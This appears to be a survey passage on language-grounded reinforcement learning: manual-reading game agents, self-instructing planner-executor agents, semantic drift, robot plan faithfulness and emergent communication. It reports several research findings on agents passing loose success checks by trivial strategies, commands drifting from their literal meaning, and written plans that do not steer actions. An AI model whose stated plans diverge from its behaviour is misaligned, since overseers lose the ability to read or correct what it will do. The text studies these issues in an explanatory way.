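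Hand-written checks can also be too loose. Many SIMA evaluations look for on-screen text that shows a task is complete, but an agent might trigger that text by accident and carry on. Where it suited the task, the SIMA Team therefore began requiring the text to stay visible for several seconds, and in some tasks they also limited what the agent could do afterwards. For tasks that no program could easily check, they collected five human ratings per video, because raters did not always agree.

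Liu and colleagues tested whether success depended on the words by creating pairs of tasks with the same scene but different instructions, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones. They discarded a game if a scripted player going for the blue targets passed the check for red too often, or vice versa. They also rejected games in which standing still, holding down the forward key or pressing random keys often led to success. Paired tasks catch only the confusions that their designers thought to include, but the idea would extend to others. For example, a robot that picks up every banana regardless of the verb would fail a pair of tasks with the instructions "pick up the banana" and "move the banana".

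## Manuals and general text as prior knowledge for an agent

Paired tasks can show whether an agent follows an instruction, because the right action changes with the words. It is harder to test whether an agent uses a manual, because the agent could also learn most of what the manual contains by playing.

### Reading a manual while planning

*Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) describes an agent that plays *Civilization II* using the game's official manual. In this strategy game, players found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. A player controls about 18 units with about 15 possible actions each, so there are around 10²¹ ways to play a single turn. The manual has 2,083 sentences, few of which are relevant to any given turn.

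The agent plans by Monte Carlo search, which means that it tries out moves in simulated games. At each turn it plays 500 of these from the current position, stops each one after 20 steps, and makes the move with the best average result. During the simulations it mostly chooses the action a with the highest estimated value Q(s, a) in position s. The manual influences this estimate in three steps:

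1. For each possible action, the network gives every sentence i in the manual a probability proportional to exp(u · φᵢ) and picks one sentence. The features φᵢ combine the sentence's words with facts about the position and the action, and u contains learned weights.
2. The network labels each word of that sentence as describing an action, describing a state, or background. The labels depend on the word and its grammatical role.
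3. The network computes Q(s, a) = w · f. The features f combine the action, the position and the labelled words, and w contains more learned weights.

Suppose some settlers are near a city and the network has picked a sentence with "irrigate" as an action word. One feature is active only when the agent considers irrigating and the action word is "irrigate". If simulated games go well when the settlers irrigate, this feature's weight grows, and picking the sentence then shifts the agent towards irrigating rather than, say, building another city.

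The agent learned to pick out relevant sentences and label their words without human annotation. It learned from R, the ratio of its score to its opponent's at the end of each simulation. The weights w change by α(R − Q)f, where α is the step size, and backpropagation uses the same error, R − Q, to adjust the choice of sentence and the labels. The score is only a rough guide to who will win, but the agent relies on it because full games take too long to simulate.

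The agent discards all its weights after every turn, because a value estimate for one position is easier to learn than one for the whole game. It therefore has to relearn the link between the word "irrigate" and the action of irrigating each turn.

The table shows how often different versions of the agent beat the game's built-in opponent.

| Version | Won within 100 steps | Won in full-length games |
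|---|---|---|
| With the manual | 53.7% | 65.4% |
| With a scrambled manual | 40.3% | – |
| Without text, network with hidden units | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Without text, simple linear estimate | 17.3% | 24.8% |

The figures for full-length games replace higher ones from 2011. A fault had made the game crash more often when the agent was losing, which inflated the win rates of every version.

### Scrambled and irrelevant text

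Removing the manual also removes the part of the network that processes it, so the agent without text has less capacity to represent the game. To separate the effect of the text from that of the extra capacity, Branavan and colleagues randomly shuffled the manual's words, which destroyed the sentences but preserved the network's size and the frequency of every word. The agent still won 40.3% of games, keeping about half of the 27.6-point gain. The other half, 13.4 points, depended on how the words were arranged.

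The scrambled manual may still contain some textual information, although Branavan and colleagues treat it as containing none. A jumbled sentence with "irrigate" in it can still match the action of irrigating, so some of the gain that remained after scrambling could come from single words and not from the larger network.

The researchers also removed parts of the language analysis. Without the labelling step, the agent won 46.7% of games. With labelling but no information about grammar, it won 39.6%, about the same as with the scrambled manual. Labels helped only when they reflected the structure of the sentence. The agent also had a small advantage because 135 of the manual's words appear in the game's own labels, but it still won 49.0% of games without the features that matched these words.

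Another test mixed the manual with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The agent picked sentences from the manual 71.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the first 25 steps, it did so 94.2% of the time. This higher early rate is consistent with the manual's content, which is for beginners and mostly covers the opening. An agent that had the manual for only the first 50 steps won 53.3% of games, almost as many as an agent that had it throughout.

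The agent therefore made some use of the sentences' meaning, but only for a narrow purpose. All versions learned the same plan of building an army and quickly overrunning the opponent. *Terra Nova* (2025), which introduces a newer environment modelled on the *Civilization* series, notes that the earlier study allowed only one way to win.

### Taking descriptions into a new game

The *Civilization* agent read about the game it was playing. In *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2017) asked whether an agent could learn to read in one game and use that skill in another. They showed people videos of simple grid games and had them describe the characters and objects, as in "Red bat that moves horizontally, left to right". Fewer than 3% of the descriptions told the player what to do.

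The agent represents each object or character on the map with two vectors. It learns one for the symbol from experience, and a network computes the other from the description. In a new game, the vectors for the new symbols start out random, but the agent keeps the network it has already trained on descriptions. If characters that "chase" the player were dangerous in the first game, the agent can treat a new character with a similar description as dangerous from the start.

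A planning module then works out how valuable each place on the map is. It imitates value iteration, which repeatedly applies the rule

V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s′|s, a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

where T is the probability of reaching the next state s′, R is the reward there, γ is the discount factor and the sum covers all possible next states. If moves always work and γ is 0.8, a friendly character worth 1 gives the neighbouring cell a value of 1, the next cell 0.8 and the one after that 0.64. The module learns to approximate this calculation without being given T or R.

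The table compares agents that had already trained on another game, with and without descriptions. In *Friends & Enemies* the player must meet friendly characters and avoid hostile ones. The other games involve crossing a road or finding an exit.

| Transfer | Average reward, with and without text | First 50,000 steps | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends & Enemies* to a faster version | 1.32 and 1.14 | 0.70 and 0.12 | 1.50 and 1.49 |
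| *Friends & Enemies* to *Freeway* | 0.73 and 0.59 | −0.01 and −0.32 | 0.85 and 0.85 |
| *Bomberman* to *Boulderchase* | 11.17 and 9.84 | 5.37 and 3.77 | 12.08 and 12.22 |

The descriptions sped up learning but made almost no difference to the final result. The agents could discover the same facts by playing for longer.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested a version that averages the word vectors and so ignores word order, though they did not try scrambled descriptions. This version scored 0.57 in *Freeway*, no better than the agent without text, and at best 10.09 in *Boulderchase*. In both games, the descriptions shared less than a fifth of their vocabulary with those from the first game, and nearly all the benefit required a network that read the words in order. The version that ignores order did best in the faster *Friends & Enemies*, where the vocabulary was the same, so an agent can apparently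 do well with familiar words alone.

The most direct evidence comes from a test in which the researchers put an unfamiliar character on the map and changed only its description. The planning module computed higher values around the character when the description was friendly and lower values when it was hostile. The agent must therefore have used the words, and it used them roughly as a person would. But this was a single illustration with no success rate. The researchers had also matched each description to its character, so the agent didn't have to work out which description applied to which character.

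### Rules that change every game

*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019), short for "Read to Fight Monsters", introduces a game whose rules change every time it is played, so an agent can't memorise them. Each game comes with a new document and a goal such as "Defeat the Order of the Forest". In one example, the document lists goblins among the members of this group, and fanatical weapons among those that beat fire monsters. The map contains a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and another weapon. To win, the agent must pick up the sword and attack the goblin. It loses if it attacks the bat or uses the wrong weapon.

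None of the combinations of monsters, groups and weapons in the test games had appeared in training. The txt2π network extends FiLM, the method used for instructions, in which the text adjusts the features of what the agent sees. In txt2π, what the agent sees also adjusts the features of the text, which helps the agent find the relevant sentences.

In the simplest version of the game, txt2π won 83% of test games, FiLM won 49% and a plainer network won 25%, which is about the win rate from choosing both the weapon and the monster at random. Weaker versions of txt2π, which also won 49%, often picked up a random weapon and then attacked the right monster. They had used the goal and part of the document but not the rule about weapons. The full txt2π's win rate varied a lot across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

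The full game has moving monsters, larger groups and more natural wording. Agents that trained on it directly won only 23% of their training games, so Zhong and colleagues increased the difficulty in stages. The resulting agents won 43% to 55% of games with new rules, while human players win consistently.

### Learning language by predicting what comes next

Reward can be a poor signal for learning descriptive language, because the best response to a sentence may depend on the task. *Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone telling a robot "I put the bowls away". If the robot is cleaning up, it should move on to the next job, but if it is serving dinner, it should fetch the bowls. In both cases, the sentence supports the same prediction, that the bowls are in the cabinet.

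The agent Dynalang learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. At every step, the model receives one image and one word or part of a word, compresses them into a single representation, and tries to predict the next representation and the reward. The policy then trains on 15-step sequences that the world model generates. If the agent reads that the plates are in the kitchen and later sees them there, it can learn the connection even if it never gets a reward for finding plates.

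Lin and colleagues tested Dynalang in a simulated home, where it received hints about where things were, how to open bins and when to turn around. It scored higher with each kind of hint than with the task alone. R2D2, an agent that learns directly from reward, did worse as the language became more varied. The tasks could be done without the hints, so Dynalang's higher scores show that it had learned to use them. There were only two training runs, though.

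General text helped too. Dynalang first learned to predict the text of two million short stories, without images or actions, and then trained on *Messenger*, a game with a manual. It did better than a version that used word vectors learned from a much larger body of text. The stories contained nothing about the game, so they must have helped with language in general.

In *Messenger*, the agent must collect a message from one character and take it to another while avoiding an enemy. The manual describes which character has which role, and the roles change between games. Dynalang learned even the hardest stage to some extent, but Lin and colleagues measured this on the training games. In *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, Nguyen and Lee (2025) retrained Dynalang and tested it on new games, where it almost never won. Dynalang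 could therefore do well in training without learning to read manuals in a way that carried over to new games.

Nguyen and Lee suspected that Dynalang had no reliable way to match sentences to characters, so they added one. For each character, their agent computes

(direction from the agent to the character) · (direction in which the character is moving)

Both directions are vectors of length 1, so the result is 1 for a character moving directly away from the agent and −1 for one moving directly toward it. An attention mechanism uses this value and the character's symbol to find the matching sentence, such as one about a ferry chasing the player.

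The new agent won all its test games in the first stage, 51.6% in the second and 35% in the third. In second-stage training, one character always chased the player, one fled and one stood still. The agent won 96.6% of new games with the same pattern, despite unfamiliar wording and roles, but only about half when the pattern changed. EMMA, an older agent that had trained on the easier stage first, won 95% of the games with changed patterns, so the failure was avoidable.

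### Suggestions from a pretrained model

A pretrained language model can advise an agent without a manual, because it has already learned from text about keys, doors and much else. One use is as a prior, a starting opinion about which actions are sensible. With the KL penalty described earlier and the language model as the reference, the best choice in a one-step task gives each action a probability proportional to

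p(a) · exp(Q(a)/β)

where p(a) is the language model's probability and Q(a) is the expected reward. Before the agent has learned anything about reward, it follows the language model. If the model gives "use the key" a probability of 0.9 and "drop the key" 0.1, the agent will come to prefer dropping it only if this is worth at least 2.2β more. A good prior saves many pointless trials, while a bad one takes time to overcome.

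*LaGO* (2026) reports that Yan and colleagues (2024) found that priors of this general kind made learning more efficient, but that such methods still need actions to be text or a limited set of choices. *LaGO* avoids this restriction by passing on the language model's knowledge as internal vectors, though a person can no longer read the advice. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) has a language model suggest actions for continuous movements, and reports faster learning than with three established exploration methods.

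Language models can also suggest what to explore. *PriorZero* (2026) describes ELLM, in which a language model proposes sub-goals and the agent gets extra reward for reaching them. In the key-and-skull game, "get the key" would be a sensible sub-goal long before the agent had opened a door. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a short strategy before acting, so that it tries different strategies and not just different actions. These agents learned tasks that were too difficult for the original model.

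Any extra reward might make an agent explore more, even a reward for following a nonsensical suggestion. A fair control would reward randomly chosen sub-goals, much as the scrambled manual kept the words but removed the advice.

### Turning rules into a program

The *Civilization* agent used the real game for its simulations and the manual for advice. A language model can now build the simulator from written rules. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five matches. The model wrote a Python program that computes the legal moves and their results. Automatic tests compared the program's predictions with the records, and the model corrected any errors. A search algorithm then used the program to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move.

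In nine of ten games, this agent beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The researchers had invented four of the games, so the model could not have learned them from the internet. The agent struggled most with gin rummy, where scoring has many steps and the program predicted less than 80% of test moves correctly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the approach with Connect Four, and the agent with the program won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing its own moves.

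A program is easier to check than a policy because people can read it and a misunderstood rule can show up as a wrong prediction. But these results don't show how much the written rules contributed. In the experiments of Lehrach and colleagues, both players had the rules and the same five records, so the comparison shows only that writing a program made better use of them. Withholding the rules, or changing one rule while keeping the records that fit both versions, would test how much the rules contributed.

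### When the model may already know the game

The simplest way to test whether a manual helps an agent is to take it away, but this is less informative with a pretrained model, because the pretraining data may have included the manual or many discussions of it. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested chatbots on *Zork*, a text adventure from 1977, with either basic instructions or detailed advice about how the game works. The advice made no apparent difference, and on average the chatbots completed less than 10% of the game. The pretraining data may already have covered the advice, or the chatbots may have failed to act on it.

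Knowing about a famous game is not enough to win it. *CivBench* (2026) tested language models on *Civilization VI*, which is widely written about online. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of eight games, Gemini 3.1 Pro one of six, and GPT-5.4 none of eight. These are too few games to rank the models, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

*RTFM* avoids the problem of models relying on prior knowledge instead of the manual. If a new manual specifies that blue keys open red doors, a model that relies on prior knowledge will try the blue door, while one that uses the manual will try the red one.

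## Agents that write their plans in natural language

In the methods described so far, people wrote the text or a language model supplied it as advice. An agent can also write instructions for itself. One part of the agent, the instructor, writes a command such as "build a dragon" based on the situation. Another part, the executor, turns the command into individual moves. A person who reads the command should know what the agent is about to do, and could replace a bad command with a better one.

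Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, call this design a latent language policy. The instructor, which is the speaker, gives each message m a probability I(m|o) based on the observation o. The executor, which is the listener, gives each action a probability E(a|m, o). Together they choose action a with probability

π(a|o) = Σₘ I(m|o) · E(a|m, o)

where the sum covers all possible messages. The reward depends on the observation and the action but not on the message, so it does not require a command to keep its English meaning. The executor also sees o for itself, so it can learn to act without the command.

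### Searching over sentences

Agents usually adapt to a new task by adjusting their weights. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, had an agent look for a useful sentence instead. One of their tests was a treasure hunt on a grid. In each task the treasure always lies in the same position relative to some landmark, for example just left of a heart, but the map keeps changing. The agent doesn't know the landmark or the position, or even that landmarks matter. It learns as follows:

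1. On 250 training tasks, the agent learns to follow human descriptions of where the treasure is by imitating an expert policy. A second network learns to write similar descriptions.
2. For a new task, which comes without a description, the second network writes 100 candidates. The agent tries each one for about ten episodes.
3. The agent keeps the description that earned the most reward, then adjusts its weights with ordinary reinforcement learning.

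The search is quick because most descriptions lead to sensible behaviour, such as walking to a landmark and digging beside it, while random changes to the weights mostly produce nonsense. On 50 new tasks, as soon as the agent had picked a description, it outperformed a version that used learned vectors instead of sentences. Adjusting the weights then improved its performance further.

The method also worked outside reinforcement learning. It correctly judged whether an image fitted a concept shared by four others 70% of the time, compared with 64% for the best alternative. On inferring a word-editing rule from five examples, it scored 76% against 62%.

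The sentences it found were not always true. In the image task, they rarely matched the correct description, although a partly correct one that mentioned a circle could be enough. In the editing task, the model scored 80% on validation problems with its own sentences and 75% with sentences people had written, which included "I have no idea". The search selects sentences that work with this particular network, but the network's weights are fixed during the search, so the words keep the uses it learned from human descriptions. The treasure hunter loses this protection when it starts adjusting its weights, because its behaviour can then move away from the sentence it chose.

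### Commands in a strategy game

For *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019) collected instructions from people playing MiniRTS, a simple strategy game. The players worked in pairs against a rule-based opponent. One wrote instructions, and the other controlled the units and was told to follow the instructions, not to try to win. The 5,392 games produced 76,045 instructions, two thirds of them distinct, ranging from "Attack" to "Send all but 1 peasant to mine". Each instruction led to about seven moves.

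Hu and colleagues trained an instructor and an executor to imitate these players. The best instructor chose from the 500 most common instructions. The table shows how the pair did against an agent that imitated the players' moves without using language, for each way the executor processed the instructions.

| Executor | Won | Lost | Drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
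| A separate label for each instruction | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| Words, ignoring their order | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
| Words in order | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

Instructions raised the win rate by 16.7 points. An executor that treated each instruction as a separate, arbitrary label, with nothing to connect "build a dragon" to "build 2 dragons", achieved half of this gain. The other half came from the words, including 3.7 points from their order, which distinguishes "attack the dragon with the archer" from "attack the archer with the dragon".

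Most of the instructor's commands made sense, and the executor mostly carried them out as a person would. But the executor sometimes acted without instructions, partly because some of the human players had done so. The instructor sometimes ordered an attack with units it didn't have.

Imitation kept the commands close to their human meaning, but it also made the agent's play depend on the quality of its human examples. Hu and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as the next step.

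### How "push red" can come to mean blue

Jacob and colleagues analysed what happens to the commands when both parts train for reward. In their simplest game, the instructor sees a triangle or a square. The executor should press a red button for the triangle and a blue one for the square, and the only messages are "push red" and "push blue". Let p be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and q the probability that the executor presses the button it hears. They succeed with probability

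pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The second term covers the cases where the instructor names the wrong button and the executor presses the other one. Training changes p in proportion to q − ½, and q in proportion to p − ½, so the sum p + q changes in proportion to p + q − 1. If the sum starts below 1, it falls until both p and q are 0. The pair then succeeds every time, with "push red" meaning "press blue".

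Suppose the executor presses the named button 70% of the time, but the instructor names the correct one only 20% of the time. These probabilities sum to 0.9, so the executor unlearns its English. Semantic drift, in which words lose their literal meaning, can therefore occur even if the executor mostly understands the words at the start.

Jacob and colleagues then added a second game in which the triangle calls for blue and the square for red. Each game has its own instructor, but both instructors share one executor and start with the same habits. If the first instructor initially names the wrong button 80% of the time, the second names the correct one 80% of the time. The first game then rewards the executor for doing the opposite of what it hears, while the second rewards it for following instructions, and at the start these two effects cancel. Because the executor presses the named button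 more often than not, both instructors learn to name the correct one, which rewards the executor for pressing the button they name. Jacob and colleagues proved that drift cannot occur in this setting if q starts above one half.

The proof applies only to very simple agents and to two games with opposite rewards. If every agent used reversed meanings, they would still earn full reward in both games, so the second game changes only which code the agents learn. In a richer game, a private meaning that works for one task can fail outright in another.

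### Measuring drift in the strategy game

To test this, Jacob and colleagues took the MiniRTS agents that had learned from people and trained them further to win. The instructor still chose from the same 500 sentences, so the grammar could not deteriorate. One pair, an instructor and an executor, trained only on the original rules. In the multitask version, three instructors shared one executor, and each instructor played under different rules about which units beat which. Under the original rules, the win rate against rule-based opponents rose from 30.3% to 65.7% for the single-task pair and to 76.5% for the multitask agents.

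Jacob and colleagues then gave both executors commands to build particular units and recorded what they built. For each type of unit named, they calculated the share of units built that were wrong, then added up these shares. The total was 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. There is no comparable total for the executor before reward training, so some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes rather than drift.

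Training particularly favored a change in the meaning of "swordman". Spearmen are slightly stronger overall under the original rules, so an executor that builds spearmen when instructed to build swordmen tends to win more. Under one of the other sets of rules, swordmen can attack dragons and spearmen can't, so the same misreading would lead to more losses.

A further test paired each executor with an instructor it had not trained with. The table shows how often each combination won. Neither executor had trained on rule variants D, E or F.

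| New instructor | Rules | Single-task executor | Single-task executor, three times the training | Multitask executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on human commands | Original | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Trained for reward | Variant D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained for reward | Variant E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Trained for reward | Variant F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |

The multitask executor's win rate was 12 to 15 percentage points higher than the single-task executor's. But it had trained on 15,000 games for each of three sets of rules, so it had played three times as many games. Its lead was only 1.5 to 4.2 points when compared with a single-task executor trained on the same total number of games, so much of its advantage may have come from the extra games rather than the variety of tasks.

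Drift was also far from complete. With the instructor trained on human data, even the single-task executor won 48.4% of games, up from 30.3% before reward training, so it must still have followed many commands in roughly their human sense. The multitask executor also relied on its commands, because its win rate on variant D fell from 88.3% to 33.2% with a random instructor.

These swaps test the executor's understanding. The reverse swap, in which an instructor trained for reward gives commands to an executor trained only on human data, would better show whether a person could rely on the instructor's commands. Jacob and colleagues did not report this test.

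Language-model agents now use similar designs. *PilotRL* (2025) optimises a planner and an executor together in its final training stage, while *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) freezes the planner as the executor learns to follow it. Freezing the planner at least prevents it from adapting to the executor's misreadings of its plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that success rates alone can't distinguish a bad plan from a good one that the agent ignored.

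### Testing whether a plan steers the action

Many robots also write short commands for themselves. In *Hi Robot* (2025), a model that handles images and text breaks a complex request into simple steps for a second model, which moves the robot. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network on human descriptions of robot movements to score how well a command matches the movement that follows, then uses those scores to train the part that writes the commands. The robot's movements were about as accurate as with ordinary supervised training.

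However, a command can match the movement without causing it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter standard for a self-driving car: if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car should turn right.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) altered the instructions and plans given to DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm and writes a short plan before every ten actions. They used ten simulated tasks set in the same scene, so only the text showed which task to do. The plan clearly influenced the robot, and so did the instruction. When the instruction named the wrong object and the model wrote its plan from it, success fell by 85.8 percentage points. Replacing that plan with the correct one recovered 47.8 points. A wrong plan with a correct instruction lowered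 success by 20.8 points.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested the same model and found that changing or removing its plans had almost no effect on success. It completed 86 of 100 attempts with its own plans, 89 with corrected plans, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no plan at all. One likely reason is that the instruction stayed correct throughout, so the robot could often succeed without the plan. Trinh and colleagues had also found that wrong plans did the most harm where only language determined the goal.

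The gripper provided more direct evidence. When the plan included grasping or releasing something, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in the rest. Some of those last cases may still be consistent with the plan, since the arm might need more than ten actions to reach an object. But when the gripper did move, it moved as planned only 37.5% of the time.

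Plans had more influence in Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. Karnik and colleagues steered its written reasoning as the model generated it, which raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. On difficult drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

A robot's plan is informative to a person only if editing it changes the robot's behaviour in the way the new words describe. Better performance is not enough to show that a robot uses its plans. *TacitVLA* (2026) describes a robot model that learns from written reasoning but doesn't wait for it when acting, and succeeds as often as a model that waits. A change in action when the plan changes is not enough either. In experiments by Karnik and colleagues, reversing the stated action in DeepThinkVLA's plans altered 18.8% of the gripper commands, while replacing the plans with gibberish altered 22.2%.

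## Referential games: invented codes, human labels and the order of training

Unlike the agents that write plans, which start from human sentences, agents in a referential game can start with no language. This lets experimenters see which meanings emerge from reward alone.

### What the invented symbols stood for

In the image game of Lazaridou and colleagues, the speaker sends one symbol to tell the listener which of two photographs is the target. The photographs show 463 kinds of object from 20 categories, such as mammals and weapons. A vision network already trained to recognise objects turns each photograph into a list of features, which the agents receive as input.

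To see whether the symbols matched human categories, the researchers grouped the objects by the symbol the speaker used most often for them. They then calculated purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. A group of three mammals and one weapon would have a purity of 75%.

In another version of the game, the speaker and listener see different photographs of the same kinds of object. If the target is a dog, the speaker might see a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston terrier. This stops the agents from relying on a detail that appears in only one photograph. The table shows the results for two speaker designs with a vocabulary of 100 symbols. The comparing speaker, unlike the plain one, has layers that compare the two photographs feature by feature.

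| Photographs | Speaker | Symbols used | Success | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both agents | Comparing | 38 | 100% | 41% |
| Same for both agents | Plain | 2 | 99% | 19% |
| Different | Comparing | 43 | 100% | 45% |
| Different | Plain | 2 | 92% | 23% |

Purity was always higher than if the speaker had assigned the same symbols at random, but it was usually far below the 100% that would mean a perfect match. The plain speaker's two symbols roughly separated living things from everything else.

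That division can't explain a 99% success rate, though. If every photograph had one of two fixed symbols, about half of all pairs would share a symbol. The listener would have to guess on those pairs, so the agents could succeed at most about 75% of the time. The speaker must therefore have chosen its symbol partly by comparing the target with the other photograph.

### Talking about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated each version of the game 100 times with the comparing speaker. They found that 96 runs with identical photographs reached their threshold of 80% success, but only 19 with different photographs did.

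In the successful runs where the speaker and listener saw identical photographs, their internal representations matched almost perfectly on which photographs were similar, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation with the vision network's original features was only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original features but −0.27 in the speaker's representation, while the similarity between photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

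In one test, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the photographs with random numbers. Agents trained on identical photographs still found the target 95% of the time, and agents trained on different photographs did so 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they switched the target to the other item in a noise pair, the speaker's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of cases.

A symbol might, for instance, mean that some feature is stronger in the target than in the other item. Two lists of random numbers differ in this way just as two photographs do. Such a code can still partly match human categories, because a feature may tend to be stronger in animals than in furniture. The noise test therefore shows that the agents could succeed without using categories, but not that their symbols were unrelated to them.

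Changing what the agents see can prevent this. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) used a larger game in which the speaker sees only the target and the listener must find it among 128 photographs. Agents trained on identical copies of each photograph found the target in over 90% of games with new photographs. They also found it in 43% or 85% of games with noise instead of photographs, depending on whether they shared a vision network. When the researchers cropped, recoloured and blurred each agent's copies differently during training, success fell to about 82% with photographs and to 0.8% with noise, the same as guessing.

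The symbols from this training matched human categories better. Some stood for things people can recognise, such as birds on branches, dogs indoors or objects that glow in the dark. Few of these have a one-word name in English. Dessì and colleagues did not test whether people could use the code.

### Why reward allows arbitrary groupings

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that a referential game can reward a code whose symbols group things arbitrarily. Suppose the speaker sees only the target, there is one other candidate drawn at random, and the listener makes the best possible use of each message. The listener has to guess only when both candidates have the same message. This happens with probability

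Σₘ P(m)²

where P(m) is how often the speaker uses message m. With 100 equally common messages, the probability is 1%, so the agents succeed 99.5% of the time. The formula contains only the frequency of each message and not what the objects sharing it have in common. A speaker could put dogs, telephones and avocados under one symbol and lose nothing.

The result is different if the listener has to reconstruct the target instead of picking it out. Ben Zion and colleagues consider a game in which the penalty is the squared distance between the listener's reconstruction and the original. If the speaker uses the same message for a dog and a telephone, the best reconstruction lies somewhere between them and is wrong for both. The speaker therefore does better by giving similar objects the same message.

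Experiments with pictures of coloured shapes supported this. Training on reconstruction reduced the variation among pictures with the same message by 48% compared with a random assignment of the same messages, while training on the referential game reduced it by 18%. However, agents trained on reconstruction found the target among 41 candidates 32% of the time, compared with 62% for agents trained on the referential game.

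### Restricting vocabulary, memory and length

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) obtained word-like symbols only after restricting the agents. Their game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. A questioner must find out two attributes of an object that only the answerer can see. Each agent sends one symbol in each of two rounds. All the agents reached 100% success on their training objects. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as a code for the whole object. This worked for only 25.6% of questions about new objects. With three symbols for questions and 12 for answers, success on new objects rose to 38.5%, but the meaning of an answer still depended on the round. The researchers then gave the answerer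 only four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, so it could not tell which round it was in. Each question symbol then stood for one attribute, and the answer "1" to the colour question always meant blue. Success on new objects rose to 74.4%, although the test included only about 13 objects.

Human languages also tend to have short words for common things. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) found that agents gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages. Their game had 1,000 inputs, the most common of which came up 13% of the time, and the speaker could send up to 30 symbols. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message length was 29.4, compared with 3.7 for English words. There was no penalty for long messages, and they produced more distinct signals in the listener's network even before training. When the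 researchers added a penalty for length, the average fell to 7.2 and common inputs got shorter messages, but fewer runs succeeded.

### Teaching the speaker human labels

Lazaridou and colleagues also tried a more direct remedy, in which the speaker had an equal chance at each step of playing the game or learning to label photographs with their usual names. There were 100 labels, one for each symbol in the vocabulary, and the two tasks shared the layers that process the photographs. The speaker could therefore learn from human labels that a photograph shows a dolphin, and from the game that naming the target helps the listener.

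The agents still reached full success. The speaker now used 88 symbols, and purity rose to 70%, compared with about 33% for a random assignment. When the target belonged to one of the labelled kinds, the speaker used the right label 47% of the time, while guessing would give 1%. In the other cases the listener still almost always found the target, so the agents earned just as much reward when their conventions differed from the human labels.

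To test whether people could understand the speaker, the researchers trained the agents on a different set of pictures, mostly of things that had no label. They selected 298 pairs on which the trained listener had succeeded and showed each pair to ten people, with the speaker's symbol replaced by its English label. Overall, people picked the target 68% of the time.

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't understand a message, they understood about 36% of the messages. The trained listener had succeeded on every one of these pairs, so people missed most of what made the messages work for the agents.

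Some successes depended on a shift of meaning. The speaker used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people chose the right picture. It used "fence" for a patch of land, and eight of ten did. Lazaridou and colleagues compare this to metonymy, referring to something by the name of a related thing. But the speaker had no word for the sea, and people had only two pictures to choose from, so "dolphin" could lead them to the sea if the other picture had even less to do with dolphins. Without the pictures, a person who heard the word would expect a dolphin.

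### Human examples before or after self-play

The labelling experiment mixed human examples and self-play from the start. Lowe and colleagues asked which should come first. They call any combination of the two supervised self-play, and they tested it in two games.

In the object game, each object has six properties, such as colour and shape, with ten possible values each, so there are a million possible objects. The speaker describes an object in six words and the listener has to reconstruct it. A program generated the target language, which stands in for a human one and has 60 words, one for each value. Lowe and colleagues calculate that a person could learn it from 14 well-chosen examples.

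In the image game, the listener must find a photograph among nine others. The target language is the English of captions that people wrote for the photographs. The agents have a vocabulary of 100 words and can use up to 15 in a message.

One study compared agents that invented a language through self-play before learning from examples with agents that learned from the examples first. It also tested using some of the examples early and saving the rest for later. It measured only how well the listener understood the target language on new inputs, not how well agents spoke it.

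Using all the examples before any self-play worked best in both games. In the object game, this minimised the number of examples the listener needed to reach 95% accuracy. In the image game, it gave the highest accuracy for a fixed total of 10,000 captions. But with fewer than 17 examples in the object game, adding self-play was no better than learning from examples alone.

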